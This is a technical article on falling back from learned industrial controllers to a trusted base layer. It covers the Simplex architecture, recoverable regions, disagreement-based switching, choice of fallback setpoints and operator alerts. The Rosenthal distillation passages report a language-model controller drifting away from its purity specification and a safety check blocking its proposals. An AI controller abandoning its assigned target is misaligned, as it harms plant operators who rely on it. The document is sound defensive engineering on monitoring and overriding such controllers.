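A sound heartbeat already requires reading each setpoint back. If the controller learns while it runs, this check can also catch undelivered commands before the controller learns from them. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains that if a thermostat never receives a command but the log records it as executed, the controller learns from an effect that its action didn't cause.

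### From holding a value to shedding everything

Shedding the learned controller at every failed reading would make it useless, so engineers usually work through milder responses first.

The mildest response to a bad measurement is to hold the last good value. The time limit should depend on how fast the true value could change. If a tank's temperature normally changes by no more than 0.1 °C a minute and the controller can tolerate an error of 1 °C, it can hold for 10 minutes. The held value also has to be sensible. In the user forum thread *disable constraint variable in mpc pro*, John describes a fired heater whose emissions analyser goes offline for about five minutes at a time for calibration. If the hold begins during a spike, the controller keeps reacting to it for those five minutes, even though it may already be over. Holding the median of the last few readings would reduce the problem.

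The next option is to substitute an estimate. In Qin and Badgwell's survey, two widely used controllers replaced a failed noncritical measurement with the model's prediction. This keeps the calculation running but removes feedback from that measurement, so one controller dropped the variable after a set time. If a critical measurement failed, both controllers turned themselves off immediately.

A controller with an explicit model copes with a dropped variable better than a trained policy does, as it does with the loss of one loop among several. A neural network needs a number in every input, so dropping a variable means feeding the network a substitute value. Unless the policy was trained with missing inputs, shedding the affected group of loops is safer.

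The Suncor boiler sheds control at three levels. If one pass estimate goes bad, that pass drops to local flow control with a sixth of the total water flow, and the controller keeps the rest. If three or more go bad, all six passes drop to local control. If the overall steam estimate goes bad, the whole controller switches off. The engineers and the plant's other stakeholders preferred this as a precaution, although they could have put only the burner under local control.

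The system should shed immediately, with no grace period, when a measurement fails for a quantity that the controller is deliberately pushing toward a limit. Steam quality is one example, because the controller had raised its average from 75.6% to 77.6%, closer to the 80% limit above which deposits can damage the tubes. The same applies to the level in a tank that fills or empties without settling, because the error accumulates. Several inputs failing at once should also trigger a shed, because the common cause is often a network or hardware fault that affects more than the failed readings. For the remaining inputs, an engineer can run the policy offline on a month of records, replace one input with a held or failed value, and see how far the setpoints move.

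Shedding doesn't help if the base layer depends on the same faulty sensor. If the tank thermometer fails, for example, dropping to automatic would leave a PID loop controlling the valve from the same false reading. The fallback for that input has to be a different measurement, or manual mode with a valve opening that the plant can tolerate.

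## Reverting while the base layer can still recover the plant

A shed with the right trigger and the right mode for every loop can still come too late. It helps only while the plant is in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the base layer can still keep the plant within all its limits. The time allowed for detecting a fault therefore depends on how the plant will behave after the base layer takes over.

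### A time budget for one limit

Suppose a reactor's temperature is 3 °C below its limit and rising by 0.5 °C a minute when the learned controller fails. The base layer will open a cooling valve, but the cooling takes two minutes to have any effect. During this dead time the temperature rises another 1 °C. The rise then takes two more minutes to slow to a stop, which adds 0.5 °C. The time left for detection is

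$$\frac{3 - 1 - 0.5}{0.5} = 3 \text{ minutes}$$

A three-minute heartbeat timeout uses all the time available for reverting, so the temperature peaks exactly at the limit. If the thermometer lags by a minute, the true temperature is 0.5 °C higher than the reading and only two minutes are left.

The same sum run backwards gives the distance from the limit that each kind of trigger needs:

| Trigger | Time until the shed | Distance needed |
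|---|---|---|
| A command check every minute | 1 minute | 2 °C |
| Heartbeat timeout | 3 minutes | 3 °C |
| Stalled-calculation timeout | 11 minutes | 7 °C |
| Variance test for a frozen sensor | 3 hours 48 minutes | 115.5 °C |

The last row means the variance test can't protect this limit. For the other rows, each extra degree of distance from the limit adds two minutes, so an engineer can either speed up detection or keep the learned controller further from it.

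The edge of the recoverable region isn't a fixed temperature, because the speed of the rise matters too. In this example, full cooling slows the rise by 0.25 °C a minute every minute. If the temperature is rising at *r* °C a minute when the base layer acts, it will rise by a further

$$2r + \frac{r^2}{2 \times 0.25} = 2r + 2r^2$$

If the temperature is rising by 0.5 °C a minute, the base layer needs a margin of 1.5 °C, as before. At 1 °C a minute it needs 4 °C, so a reactor 3 °C below its limit is already too close for the base layer to recover. An alarm based only on temperature would treat both cases alike.

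### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were trying out untrusted controllers on running plants long before learned control. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose research department had found better setpoints and demonstrated them on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install them because the last attempt to change the control code had brought the whole process down. Their solution was Simplex, in which simple, trusted software guards a complex, untrusted controller. In one demonstration, audience members put bugs of their choice into a program that balanced an inverted pendulum, and none degraded the control. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied Simplex to a process that deposits thin films in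 semiconductor manufacturing.

With a learned controller in the untrusted role, Simplex works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The trusted controller computes its own command from the same measurements, so that it can take over at any moment.
3. A decision module works out where the plant could be by the next check if the learned controller stays in charge.
4. If the trusted controller could still recover the plant from there, the proposed command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over immediately.
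5. The learned controller gets control back once the plant is well inside the recoverable region.

Step 4 doesn't require anyone to judge whether the command is good. Sha (2008) argues in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that a command of unknown correctness is safe to execute if the resulting state stays within the simple controller's stability margin. The proof then covers only the trusted parts. These parts must not be corrupted by faults in the complex software, they must run on time, and the simple controller must keep working despite those faults. A DCS on its own hardware largely meets the first two requirements.

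The 1995 report measured safety as distance from a boundary, which ignores speed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition. A set of states is recoverable if every state in it is within the limits, and the trusted controller, starting from any of them, keeps the plant in the set forever. The decision module shrinks this set by the furthest the plant could move in one control period, and switches to the trusted controller as soon as the plant is outside the smaller set.

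For the reactor, suppose the module checks once a minute and full heating can speed up the rise as quickly as full cooling slows it. In the worst case, the learned controller passes a check and then calls for full heating until the next one. The temperature rises 1 °C during the dead time, 0.625 °C while the extra heat takes effect, and 1.125 °C while the cooling stops the rise, for a total of 2.75 °C. If the current trend continued for that minute instead, the total would be 2 °C.

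If the temperature starts 3 °C below the limit, the worst-case rule sheds the learned controller at the next check, when 2.5 °C remain, and the temperature peaks 1 °C below the limit. A rule that assumes the trend will continue sheds the controller two minutes later, and the temperature reaches the limit. However, the worst-case rule will sometimes shed a controller that was about to bring the temperature back down by itself.

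### Shields, filters and blends

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, in which a system monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. In the aircraft example in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the backup controller is just a fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the safe controller doesn't have to match what the advanced one can do. A base layer that can hold a column steady but can't optimize it could therefore serve as the safe controller.

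A shield blocks or replaces individual unsafe actions while the learned policy stays in control. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible; limiting a 90 °C setpoint to 70 °C is a crude example. A third approach blends the two controllers' commands, giving the trusted one more weight as the plant nears a limit. A shed, by contrast, replaces the whole controller.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* and prefer Simplex. Near a limit, small fluctuations can turn a filter on and off repeatedly, which makes the command chatter and wears out actuators. Blended commands can cancel each other out or hold the plant at an unintended equilibrium. Another option is to compute, while the plant runs, every state it could soon reach, but this is usually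 too slow for a small computer on a tight control cycle.

The speed argument is weaker in a process plant. A supervisor that writes every five minutes leaves plenty of time to simulate the next half hour before each write. The check on Rosenthal's distillation column did this. A single simulation takes much less computation than finding every reachable state, but it proves less.

### Shedding when the two controllers disagree

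Simplex requires working out the recoverable region. A simpler trigger avoids this by comparing the learned controller's command with the one the fallback would have sent. Sha and colleagues suggested this comparison in 1995 as an optional diagnostic, and expected it to work best far from the setpoint, where any reasonable controller commands a large correction in the same direction.

Lu and Mo (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Switching Controller Design for Partially Observed Linear-Gaussian Systems*, turn the idea into a rule with a proof. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> be the learned controller's command and *u*<sub>0</sub> the fallback's. The plant normally receives *u*<sub>1</sub>, but if

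$$\lVert u_1 - u_0 \rVert \ge M$$

it receives *u*<sub>0</sub> for the next *t* steps. Both controllers update their internal memory with the command that the plant actually received, which is tracking again.

The guarantee concerns the long-run average of a quadratic cost, which adds up squared deviations of the plant and squared control effort. For any *M*, any *t* and any learned controller, even one that would destabilize the plant, this cost *J* satisfies

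$$J \le c_1 M^2 + c_2$$

where the constants depend on the plant, the fallback and the noise. The reason is fairly intuitive. The command that reaches the plant never differs from the fallback's by more than *M*, so the learned controller can do no more than a disturbance of that size, and the fallback loop is stable enough to absorb it.

Suppose a fallback loop removes 20% of any temperature error at each step, and one extra point of valve opening adds 0.1 °C per step. With *M* = 4 points, the learned controller can add at most 0.4 °C per step. The error stops growing at 2 °C, where the 20% correction equals 0.4 °C.

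That figure leaves out the noise. Gaussian noise has no maximum, so Lu and Mo can bound the average cost but can't guarantee that the temperature will never cross a limit. The proof also assumes that the plant is linear and that the fallback stabilizes it from any state. A real cooling valve can't open beyond 100%, so the fallback can recover the plant only from a limited region, and the rule never checks whether the plant is still in it. But the proof uses only the size of the disagreement, so this part of the result should also hold for a neural network, although the paper specifies linear controllers.

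A second result covers the cost of false alarms. If the learned controller is itself linear and stabilizing, and the fallback period is long enough, the extra cost due to switching shrinks in proportion to

$$t^{1/4} e^{-cM^2}$$

Raising *M* therefore removes unnecessary switching very quickly, while the bound on the damage from a bad controller grows only with *M*<sup>2</sup>.

Lu and Mo tested the rule on a simplified linear version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, with *M* = 1 and *t* = 10. Switching stopped the plant from diverging under a marginally unstable controller, and it rarely interfered with a good one. But the fallback in this test always sent a command of zero, so the rule amounted to a limit on the size of the learned controller's command. The test therefore provides little evidence about how two working controllers would disagree in practice.

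The hard part in a plant is choosing *M*. People install a learned controller because its setpoints differ from the usual ones, so a small *M* would make the plant revert to conventional control even when the learned controller is working as intended. Disagreements recorded in shadow mode are a sensible starting point. The signals also need scaling first, as with the wind turbine's criterion.

### Why switching back and forth can be dangerous

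Switching quickly between two controllers can destabilize the plant even if each controller is stable on its own. For example, suppose a plant has two linked temperatures with errors *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. At each step, the active controller halves both errors, but the learned controller also adds twice the old *x*<sub>2</sub> to *x*<sub>1</sub>, while the fallback adds twice the old *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>2</sub>.

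If the errors start at 0 and 1 °C and the learned controller stays in charge, *x*<sub>1</sub> rises to 2 °C and then dies away. The fallback alone would be just as stable. If control alternates at every step, however, *x*<sub>2</sub> grows from 1 °C to 4.25 °C after two steps and to 19 °C after four. This happens because each controller temporarily increases one error before removing it, and fast switching replaces the controller before it can remove the error.

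The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, meaning that a controller has to stay in charge for a set period after a switch. With five steps in each controller, the 1 °C error falls to 0.39 °C over a full cycle. But a dwell time must never delay a shed, so only the fallback can have one. If the learned controller returns and has to be shed again after one step, the error grows by 27% per cycle with five steps of fallback and shrinks by 24% with six. The fallback's dwell time therefore has to be long enough for the error to shrink even if the learned controller fails again as soon as it returns.

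Hysteresis achieves something similar by separating the plant states that trigger each switch. Mehmood and colleagues switch to the trusted controller if the plant could leave the recoverable set within one control period, but switch back only if it couldn't do so within *m* periods. After the learned controller returns, the condition for switching to the trusted controller can't recur for at least *m* periods. They prove that the plant stays within its limits, but not that the errors die out, so it makes sense to use a dwell time as well.

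### Can anyone know the recoverable region?

The main objection to this is that nobody has a usable map of the recoverable region. Jäger and colleagues point out that the system is unsafe if the estimated region is too large, but if it is too small, the learned controller has to hand back control so often that there is little point in having it. Any estimate also comes from a model, which may be wrong.

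Estimates of how long a system can still recover from a fault can be very tight. In *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems*, Tabatabaeipour and Blanke calculate the longest time a fault can last before the system leaves the region from which it would recover. For a generator connected to a large power grid, with a short circuit on the line, the calculated time was 0.671 seconds and 50,000 simulated runs gave 0.6742 seconds, a difference of about half a percent.

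This is impressive, but the generator model has only two state variables, while Rosenthal's model of one distillation column has 82. The generator model also describes exactly what the plant does during the fault, and a learned controller can fail in too many ways for a single set of fault equations to cover.

Jäger and colleagues respond to the criticism of overcaution by computing many regions in advance, each for a narrow range of conditions, and choosing among them while the system runs. The decision module can also choose between several trusted controllers. Their checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The design kept a small wheeled robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it also worked with a learned controller. The result shows that a fine-grained region can be quick to use, but it doesn't show that one could be computed for a refinery,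 because the robot's model has only two error variables, sideways position and heading.

*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks at run time. A system designed this way can return to the last course of action that passed its checks. It doesn't need a map of the whole region of recoverable states, but it still needs a model to predict where the plant will go.

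The doubt about the model is harder to answer. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha acknowledge in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change a system's dynamics so much that the original Simplex design no longer works, and they propose a more robust version. In the reactor, fouling on the cooling surface could halve the cooling power. The temperature would then rise another 1 °C, instead of 0.5 °C, before the cooling stopped it, and the detection budget would fall from three minutes to two. A three-minute timeout that was just adequate when the plant was clean would now be too long, and nothing on the operator's screen would show it.

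A plant could depend less on a model by restricting its learned controller to conditions in which the base layer has a long record of controlling the plant successfully on its own. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle. Operating history is better evidence than a doubtful model, but this restriction excludes the unusual operating points where a learned controller may be most useful.

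For a slow plant with a few critical limits, a rough time budget with a generous margin is probably good enough. The engineer needs only pessimistic estimates of the dead time and the cooling power, not a map of the whole region. The objection holds where limits interact or the most profitable operating point is at a limit. In Rosenthal's simulations, 534 of the safety check's 590 interventions occurred because the product specification was exactly at a safety limit, and a wider margin would have caused more.

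### Shedding because conditions are unfamiliar

The Mahalanobis check on unusual input combinations can serve as an out-of-distribution trigger, which acts when conditions are unlike the policy's training data. Another option is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar conditions.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) use uncertainty to decide whether a trained policy should go into service. Their software searches for the conditions in which the policy fails, estimates its probability of failure, and adds a safety allowance based on 500 other policies. It allows the policy to run if the total is at most 5% and rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5%. Otherwise it abstains, and the plant stays with PID or a model-based controller.

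In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the policies that the method approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. None of the 14 alternatives, which included a deep ensemble, combined an error rate below 5% with decisions on more than 85% of policies.

The formal guarantee is weaker than these results. Under it, a policy has at most a 10% chance of being both approved and unsafe. If the software approves half of all policies, up to 20% of the approved ones could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies only if the new policy comes from the same population as the 500 and the plant's disturbances match the ones in the specification.

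This is a single decision before deployment, so it can't trigger a shed during operation. At run time, unfamiliar inputs are mostly useful as an early warning, because they make the next command harder to predict. They don't show that the plant is near a limit, and a plant can also reach a limit under familiar conditions. But they are a good reason to stop assuming that the current trend will continue. In the reactor, the decision module could raise its shedding threshold from 2 °C to the worst-case 2.75 °C while the inputs look unusual.

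Immediately shedding control to the base layer could be the wrong response to unfamiliar conditions, because they may be just as new to the base layer as to the policy. On Rosenthal's column, for example, the changed feed rates were also new to the PID loops. It is safer to act on the first signs of unfamiliar conditions, while the plant is still close to conditions the PID loops can handle.

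## Choosing the settings to fall back to

Even when a learned controller hands control back in time, each loop still needs a setpoint to hold afterwards. For example, suppose the controller lets a building's chilled water warm up overnight because there is little to cool. Just before 05:00 it raises the setpoint from 8 °C to 9 °C, and then it hands control back with the water at 8.4 °C. When the building fills with people at 08:00, the plant will need water at 6 °C.

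There are six common fallbacks, and each one does something different to this plant:

| Fallback | Chilled-water setpoint | Safe when | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setpoint | 9 °C | The last command was sound and would suit the plant for hours | The load changes, or the value was one step in a sequence |
| Use the current measurement | 8.4 °C | Any movement is risky and nobody knows the right target | A passing disturbance or a faulty reading becomes the target |
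| Restore the operator's last value | 7 °C, entered in April | The value is recent and conditions are similar | The value is out of date |
| Go to a precomputed conservative value | 6 °C | Someone has checked it over the full range of loads | It protects one limit and strains another |
| Resume the rule-based setpoint | 11 °C now, 6 °C from 08:00 | Someone maintains the rules | The rules are poor, or change sharply soon after the shed |
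| Drive the outputs to zero | None, the chillers stop | The plant is safe without energy | Cooling or circulation stops when the plant needs it |

The rule-based figures come from a real campus plant described in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025). The plant's existing rules keep the supply water at about 6 °C during working hours and about 11 °C at other times. The paper's learned controller avoids the problem because it adjusts only the water flow and leaves the temperature to the rules.

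### Holding the last setpoint

Holding the last setpoints is popular because nothing changes when control is handed back. But a chilled-water setpoint of 9 °C that is fine at 05:00 is too warm by 08:30, because a cooling coil's capacity is roughly proportional to the difference between the air and water temperatures. With air at 24 °C, 9 °C water provides about a sixth less cooling than 6 °C water, and it also removes less moisture.

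A similar choice arises when an unreliable network loses control commands. *To zero or to hold control inputs with lossy links?* (Schenato, 2009) compares repeating the last command with applying zero whenever a command goes missing, using the best controller gain for each strategy. Neither strategy always performed better, even for a system with one variable. Which did better depended on how often commands went missing and on how the performance measure weighted errors against control effort.

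Zero in this model means the steady-state input, which in a plant would be the normal valve opening, not a closed valve. Suppose a tank level is 10 cm too high and the controller removes a fifth of the error at each step. The link fails after the first command has lowered the level by 2 cm, leaving it 8 cm too high. Repeating that command brings the level to its target after four more steps, while sending zero leaves it 8 cm too high. But repeating the command for nine steps leaves the level 10 cm too low. Schenato treats the loss of commands as temporary, but after a shed no new command is coming, so a held correction must eventually be ended.

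A controller can specify in advance when a setpoint ends and what replaces it. Schenato mentions controllers that send a short series of future commands with each message, so that the actuator can follow the stored commands if later messages go missing. The controller that set the buffer tank's inflow to 12 cubic metres an hour could have sent "12 until 14:00, then 10". This is easy for a controller that plans ahead, but many learned policies choose only the next action. For these policies, an engineer can still give every setpoint an expiry time and a replacement value.

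### When the held value has already drifted

Rosenthal's distillation simulations include a case where the last value was itself part of the fault. Whenever the safety check rejected a pair of purity targets, it substituted the last pair it had accepted. This wasn't a shed, because the language model stayed in control, but the check still needed a fallback value.

Rosenthal measured the accumulated error after a 20% rise in feed, at the operating point where the language model tended to abandon the specification. The check reduced the median error over ten runs from 6.40 to 0.49. The conventional model-based controller's error was about 0.38 across the wider set of operating points, so the check removed most of the excess error.

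The check didn't bring the column back to specification, though, because it had accepted the early steps of the drift and the target it held was already off specification. No run that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the hour, with or without the check. In the first set of runs, 7 of the 48 blocked proposals were the language model's attempts to return to specification, which the check rejected because the simulated path back from the drifted state broke a limit. None of the 47 blocked proposals in a repeat were of this kind, so such blocks may be rare.

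Another result from the same study suggests how much the choice of fallback value matters. With the corrected prompt and no safety check, the language model held the original specification in all ten runs, and the median error was 0.126, about a quarter of 0.49. A fallback to the specification would probably have given an error between those two values, because returning to the specification from a drifted state is harder than never leaving it. The same substitution rule worked well at the normal operating point, where the last accepted target was the specification itself. After a 20% fall in feed, it cut the median error from 0.198 to 0.061.

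Across the whole evaluation, the check blocked 590 proposals:

- 318 blocks replaced an off-specification target with the specification
- 221 replaced the specification with itself, which changed nothing
- 51 ended the run, because the check had not yet accepted any target that it could substitute.

A real plant can't end the run, so the base layer needs a stored fallback before the learned controller writes its first setpoint. In Rosenthal's simulated column, falling back to the specification wouldn't have been enough, because the specification was itself the rejected proposal in 50 of the 51 cases. It sat exactly on a purity limit that the column briefly overshot. Rosenthal prefers to move the specification slightly inside the limit. These numbers come from a single-author preprint on one column, but any check that accepts small steps one at a time can end up holding a bad value.

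### The current measurement and the operator's last value

Setting the setpoint to the current measurement has the same effect as setpoint tracking, in that nothing moves but the old target is lost. In the cooling example, the plant would settle at 8.4 °C only because the water happened to be at that temperature on its way from 8 °C to 9 °C. This option is best kept for a plant that is far from its target, where a large correction could do more harm than waiting for an operator. It should never be used after a shed caused by a suspect sensor, because a failed thermometer that reads 0 °C would make the fallback setpoint 0 °C.

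The last value the operator entered at least reflects a decision by someone who knew the plant. But it may be out of date, because if the learned controller works well, the operator may have no reason to enter a new one for months. The base layer should therefore store the time each value was entered and ignore any value older than, say, a day.

Software can also select this option without anyone noticing. VOLTTRON's *Modbus Driver* documentation describes an optional column in a configuration file that holds a default for each point. When a control program reverts a point, the point returns to that default. If the column is empty, it returns to the last known value not set by a control program. An engineer who skips the column therefore chooses the operator's last value, however old.

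### Conservative values and rule-based setpoints

A precomputed value is the easiest fallback to test because it is the same every time. To choose one, an engineer can simulate the base layer over the full range of loads and pick a setpoint that stays within every limit without further adjustment. But a setpoint described as "conservative" is usually conservative with respect to only one limit. Chilled water at 6 °C keeps the building comfortable, but it uses more energy and could overload a chiller while the water is cooling to that temperature. If two limits conflict, there may be no single safe value, in which case the plant needs one value for the day and another for the night.

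A fixed value also loses any correction for a faulty instrument, as with the heated tank's drifting thermometer. In the trials with Trane, Luo and colleagues report that one chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45 °F. The learned controller learned to compensate by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which delivered water at 45 °F. A fallback of 45 °F would have delivered 43 °F, which is safe but wastes some energy. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2 °F too low instead, the same fallback would have delivered 47 °F and exceeded the limit. The stored value therefore needs a margin for calibration errors.

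Rule-based setpoints change with the time of day and the weather, so they can remain suitable for much longer than a fixed value. In a building that uses BACnet, where the lowest priority number wins, the rules can keep writing their setpoints at a higher priority number while the learned controller is in control. According to deviceWISE's *Priority Write* page, each of a point's sixteen priority levels holds either a command or NULL, which means no command.

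Suppose the learned controller writes 9 °C at level 10 and the rules write a setpoint at level 12. Setting level 10 to NULL makes the rules' current setpoint take effect immediately. But if a technician left 12 °C at level 11 last winter, that command takes over instead, and it would have gone unnoticed while the learned controller was running. Another easy mistake is writing 0 instead of NULL, which leaves a valid command at level 10 for water at 0 °C.

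The timing of a shed can also be awkward. On the campus schedule, a shed at 05:00 raises the setpoint from 9 °C to 11 °C, and three hours later the rules drop it to 6 °C, just as people arrive. The plant presumably copes with that drop every working day, but an engineer should check whether it still can when the learned controller has left a different number of chillers running.

Rules also work well only if someone keeps them tuned. The engineers in the Trane trials tuned the rule-based controller before the comparison began, so the learned controller had an unusually good fallback. Few plants are likely to keep tuning rules that rarely run.

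### Driving the outputs to zero

Some equipment sets its outputs to zero instead of holding them. A Watlow controller manual on ManualsOnline describes a timer that monitors contact from a host computer. If contact stops for longer than the timeout, the controller puts every control output in manual at zero and switches on a separate signal that can sound an alarm. The default timeout is two minutes, and the host can set it from one second to about 18 minutes.

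Shutting off a heater removes the source of danger. An unattended oven is a good candidate for this, because a cold batch is less serious than a fire. But the heated tank, with its steam valve closed, cools from 60 °C to about 35 °C in half an hour. If the valve had held its 40% opening, the tank would have stayed at 60 °C and nobody would have noticed that the host was gone.

Setting an output to zero is dangerous when that output protects the plant. If a reactor's cooling valve closes, the reaction keeps producing heat with nothing to remove it. Plants often install cooling valves that open when they lose their signal, so an engineer has to check whether a zero output opens or closes the valve.

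The Watlow timer also stops the PID loops from controlling by putting them in manual, even though they could have kept holding their setpoints without the host. This makes the timer closer to a trip than to a fallback, and a poor choice for a learned controller that only trims setpoints.

### Moving there gradually

Besides a fallback value, the base layer needs a rate at which to move to it. In the cooling example, moving from 9 °C to 6 °C at 0.5 °C every ten minutes takes an hour. A single step is faster, but it could start another chiller.

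Suppose the pumps circulate 60 kg of water a second, and the building returns it 6 °C warmer than it left. The chiller is then removing about 1,500 kW, out of a capacity of 2,000 kW. A trip around the pipes takes 28 minutes. If the setpoint drops to 6 °C in one step, the water coming back is still at 15 °C for most of half an hour, so the chiller has to cool it by 9 °C:

$$60 \times 4.19 \times 9 \approx 2{,}260 \text{ kW}$$

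That is more than one chiller can deliver, so the automatic sequence may start a second. With the ramp, the supply temperature drops by at most 1.5 °C during one trip around the pipes. The chiller then has to cool the water by at most 7.5 °C, which takes about 1,890 kW, so one chiller is enough.

A chiller that starts unnecessarily can run for much longer than the step that caused it to start. Luo and colleagues let the chillers turn on and off at most once every two hours. Under a similar rule, 28 minutes of extra demand could keep a second chiller running until 07:00. In their data, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 700 kW, but less at about 2,800 kW.

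The ramp has to finish before the plant needs the new setpoint. After a shed at 05:00, it finishes two hours early, but after a shed at 07:30, the setpoint is only down to 7.5 °C when people arrive. In the later case, a step is better if the morning load will require a second chiller anyway, because the step starts that chiller only half an hour early.

A ramp also uses up some of the plant's remaining margin. Reducing the buffer tank's inflow from 12 to 10 cubic metres an hour over one hour adds another cubic metre to the tank. That's acceptable if the tank has 3 cubic metres of room. If it has only 0.8, the inflow has to drop at once for the plant to stay recoverable.

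The ramp has to run in the base layer, since the supervisor may no longer be working. For loops that shed to automatic, the setpoint rate limits that National Instruments describes could provide the ramp.

There is little published field data on how well handovers like this go. The Trane trials switched between the learned controller and the rules every day for about three months at each site, giving dozens of planned handovers. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after each one from their analysis so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. This makes sense for measuring energy savings, but it also leaves out the hours when a badly chosen fallback would do its harm.

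### Settings that have to change together

The learned controller at one of the Trane sites chose twelve settings at once. They included the temperature of each chiller, the flow of condenser water (which carries heat from the chillers to the cooling towers), and the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use. These settings depend on one another, so choosing a safe value for each separately isn't enough.

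For example, suppose each of three condenser pumps can deliver between 700 and 1,800 gallons a minute. The learned controller has been running one pump at 1,500, and the fallback is three pumps delivering 4,500 in total. If the flow setpoint changes first, one pump would have to deliver 4,500 gallons a minute, two and a half times its maximum. If the other two pumps start first, each pump would deliver only 500, which is below its minimum. The safe order is to start the second pump, raise the total flow to 3,000, start the third, and then raise the total flow to 4,500.

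Some plants also have different operating modes. Luo and colleagues describe plants that can switch to free cooling in cold weather, which chills the water without running the compressors. If the learned controller has left the plant in free cooling on a mild night, the plant may be unable to reach a new setpoint of 6 °C until the fallback switches the compressors back on.

Reverting the settings one at a time can also leave some of them unreverted. VOLTTRON can revert a single point or every writable point on a device, but a chiller and its pumps may be separate devices. If another program has reserved the pumps, for example, VOLTTRON returns an error instead of reverting them, and the chiller could return to its fallback settings while the pumps keep the learned controller's.

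It is safer to store the fallback as one complete set of values with a fixed order for applying them, and to confirm each change before making the next. If a change fails, the sequence stops, so the plant must be able to run for a while at every intermediate combination. All the values should also come from the same source, because a chiller setpoint from the operator and a pump count from the rules could be a combination that nobody has ever run.

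### Google's 2018 design

Google's data-centre cooling system combined several of these options. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, three of which concern the fallback. If the learned controller violates a safety constraint, the system automatically fails over to a "neutral state". A smooth transfer prevents sudden changes during the failover. On-site rules and heuristics serve as the backup when the plant leaves AI control. Operators can end AI control at any time.

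The post doesn't define the neutral state or its relation to the rules. One plausible reading is that the system falls back first to a safe holding position and then to the rules. The post also gives no ramp rates or count of failovers. As a company's description of its own system, it's useful evidence of what the engineers thought necessary, but it doesn't show how well the fallback worked.

Google also restricted the learned controller to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings. This probably helped too, because a narrow range keeps the plant close to its fallback settings, so any ramp is short.

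It is unclear whether this controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as a confirmed case because it might have been predictive control, while Luo and colleagues say their own reinforcement-learning algorithm is similar to it. The fallback doesn't depend on which it was, because trained neural networks made the decisions either way.

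### Matching the fallback to the cause

The right fallback depends on what caused the shed. If the link failed, the last command was probably sound and the link may be back within minutes, so holding the setpoint for a short time avoids an unnecessary ramp down and back up. If a check rejected the learned controller's commands, the last accepted command may already be part of the problem, as it was in Rosenthal's column. The base layer should then go straight to a fixed value or the rules.

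The plant determines how long a hold can last. The chilled water has to reach 6 °C by 08:00 and the ramp takes an hour, so the base layer can hold 9 °C until 07:00 at the latest. The buffer tank has 3 cubic metres of room, and the ramp will use 1 cubic metre. The hold fills the tank at 2 cubic metres an hour, so it can last at most an hour. Holding for the full hour would leave the tank exactly full at the end of the ramp, so half an hour is a more sensible limit.

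## Telling the operator that control has been handed back

If a fallback suits the plant for only an hour, somebody needs to know when it started. A well-engineered, bumpless shed makes the change harder to notice, because it sets off no deviation alarms and the trends on the screen look the same as before. A changed mode label is also easy to miss, since one operator can be responsible for thousands of measurements and hundreds of motors and loops, according to the textbook *Advanced Control Unleashed*.

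### What the operator needs to know

Suppose a learned controller writes setpoints to twelve loops, one of which controls the buffer tank's inflow. Ahead of a busy period at 16:00, the inflow is again 12 cubic metres an hour and the outflow is 10. At 14:00 the inflow meter fails, and the inflow loop drops to manual with its valve at 48%. Nobody has tested the policy without that loop, so the other eleven shed to automatic. The tank has 3 cubic metres of room left, and a separate trip shuts off the inflow when only half a cubic metre remains.

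| The operator needs to know | Message at 14:00 |
|---|---|
| What changed | Learned controller off, all twelve loops shed |
| Why | Inflow meter failed; server and network healthy |
| Modes and settings in force | Inflow in manual, valve at 48%; eleven loops in automatic at their fallback setpoints |
| What the controller was doing | Filling the buffer tank for 16:00 |
| What happens if nobody acts | Tank gains 2 cubic metres an hour, inflow trips at 15:15 |
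| What to do | Close the inflow valve to about 40% before 15:15 |

The reason for the shed determines who has to fix the problem. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) recommends displays that help nuclear plant operators tell whether a fault is in the automation or in the equipment it controls. Here a technician should check the meter rather than the server.

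The controller's intention is the hardest item to give the operator. FAA's *Automation*, part of an American design standard, calls for it alongside mode, function and output. A conventional predictive controller plans several moves ahead, so software can display the plan. But *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) found that operator displays for these controllers relied on tables of numbers. *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and human operators* (Ranjan and Kaisare) cites cases where operators switched such controllers off because they didn't understand the moves, so they are unlikely to have known which move was unfinished when they took over.

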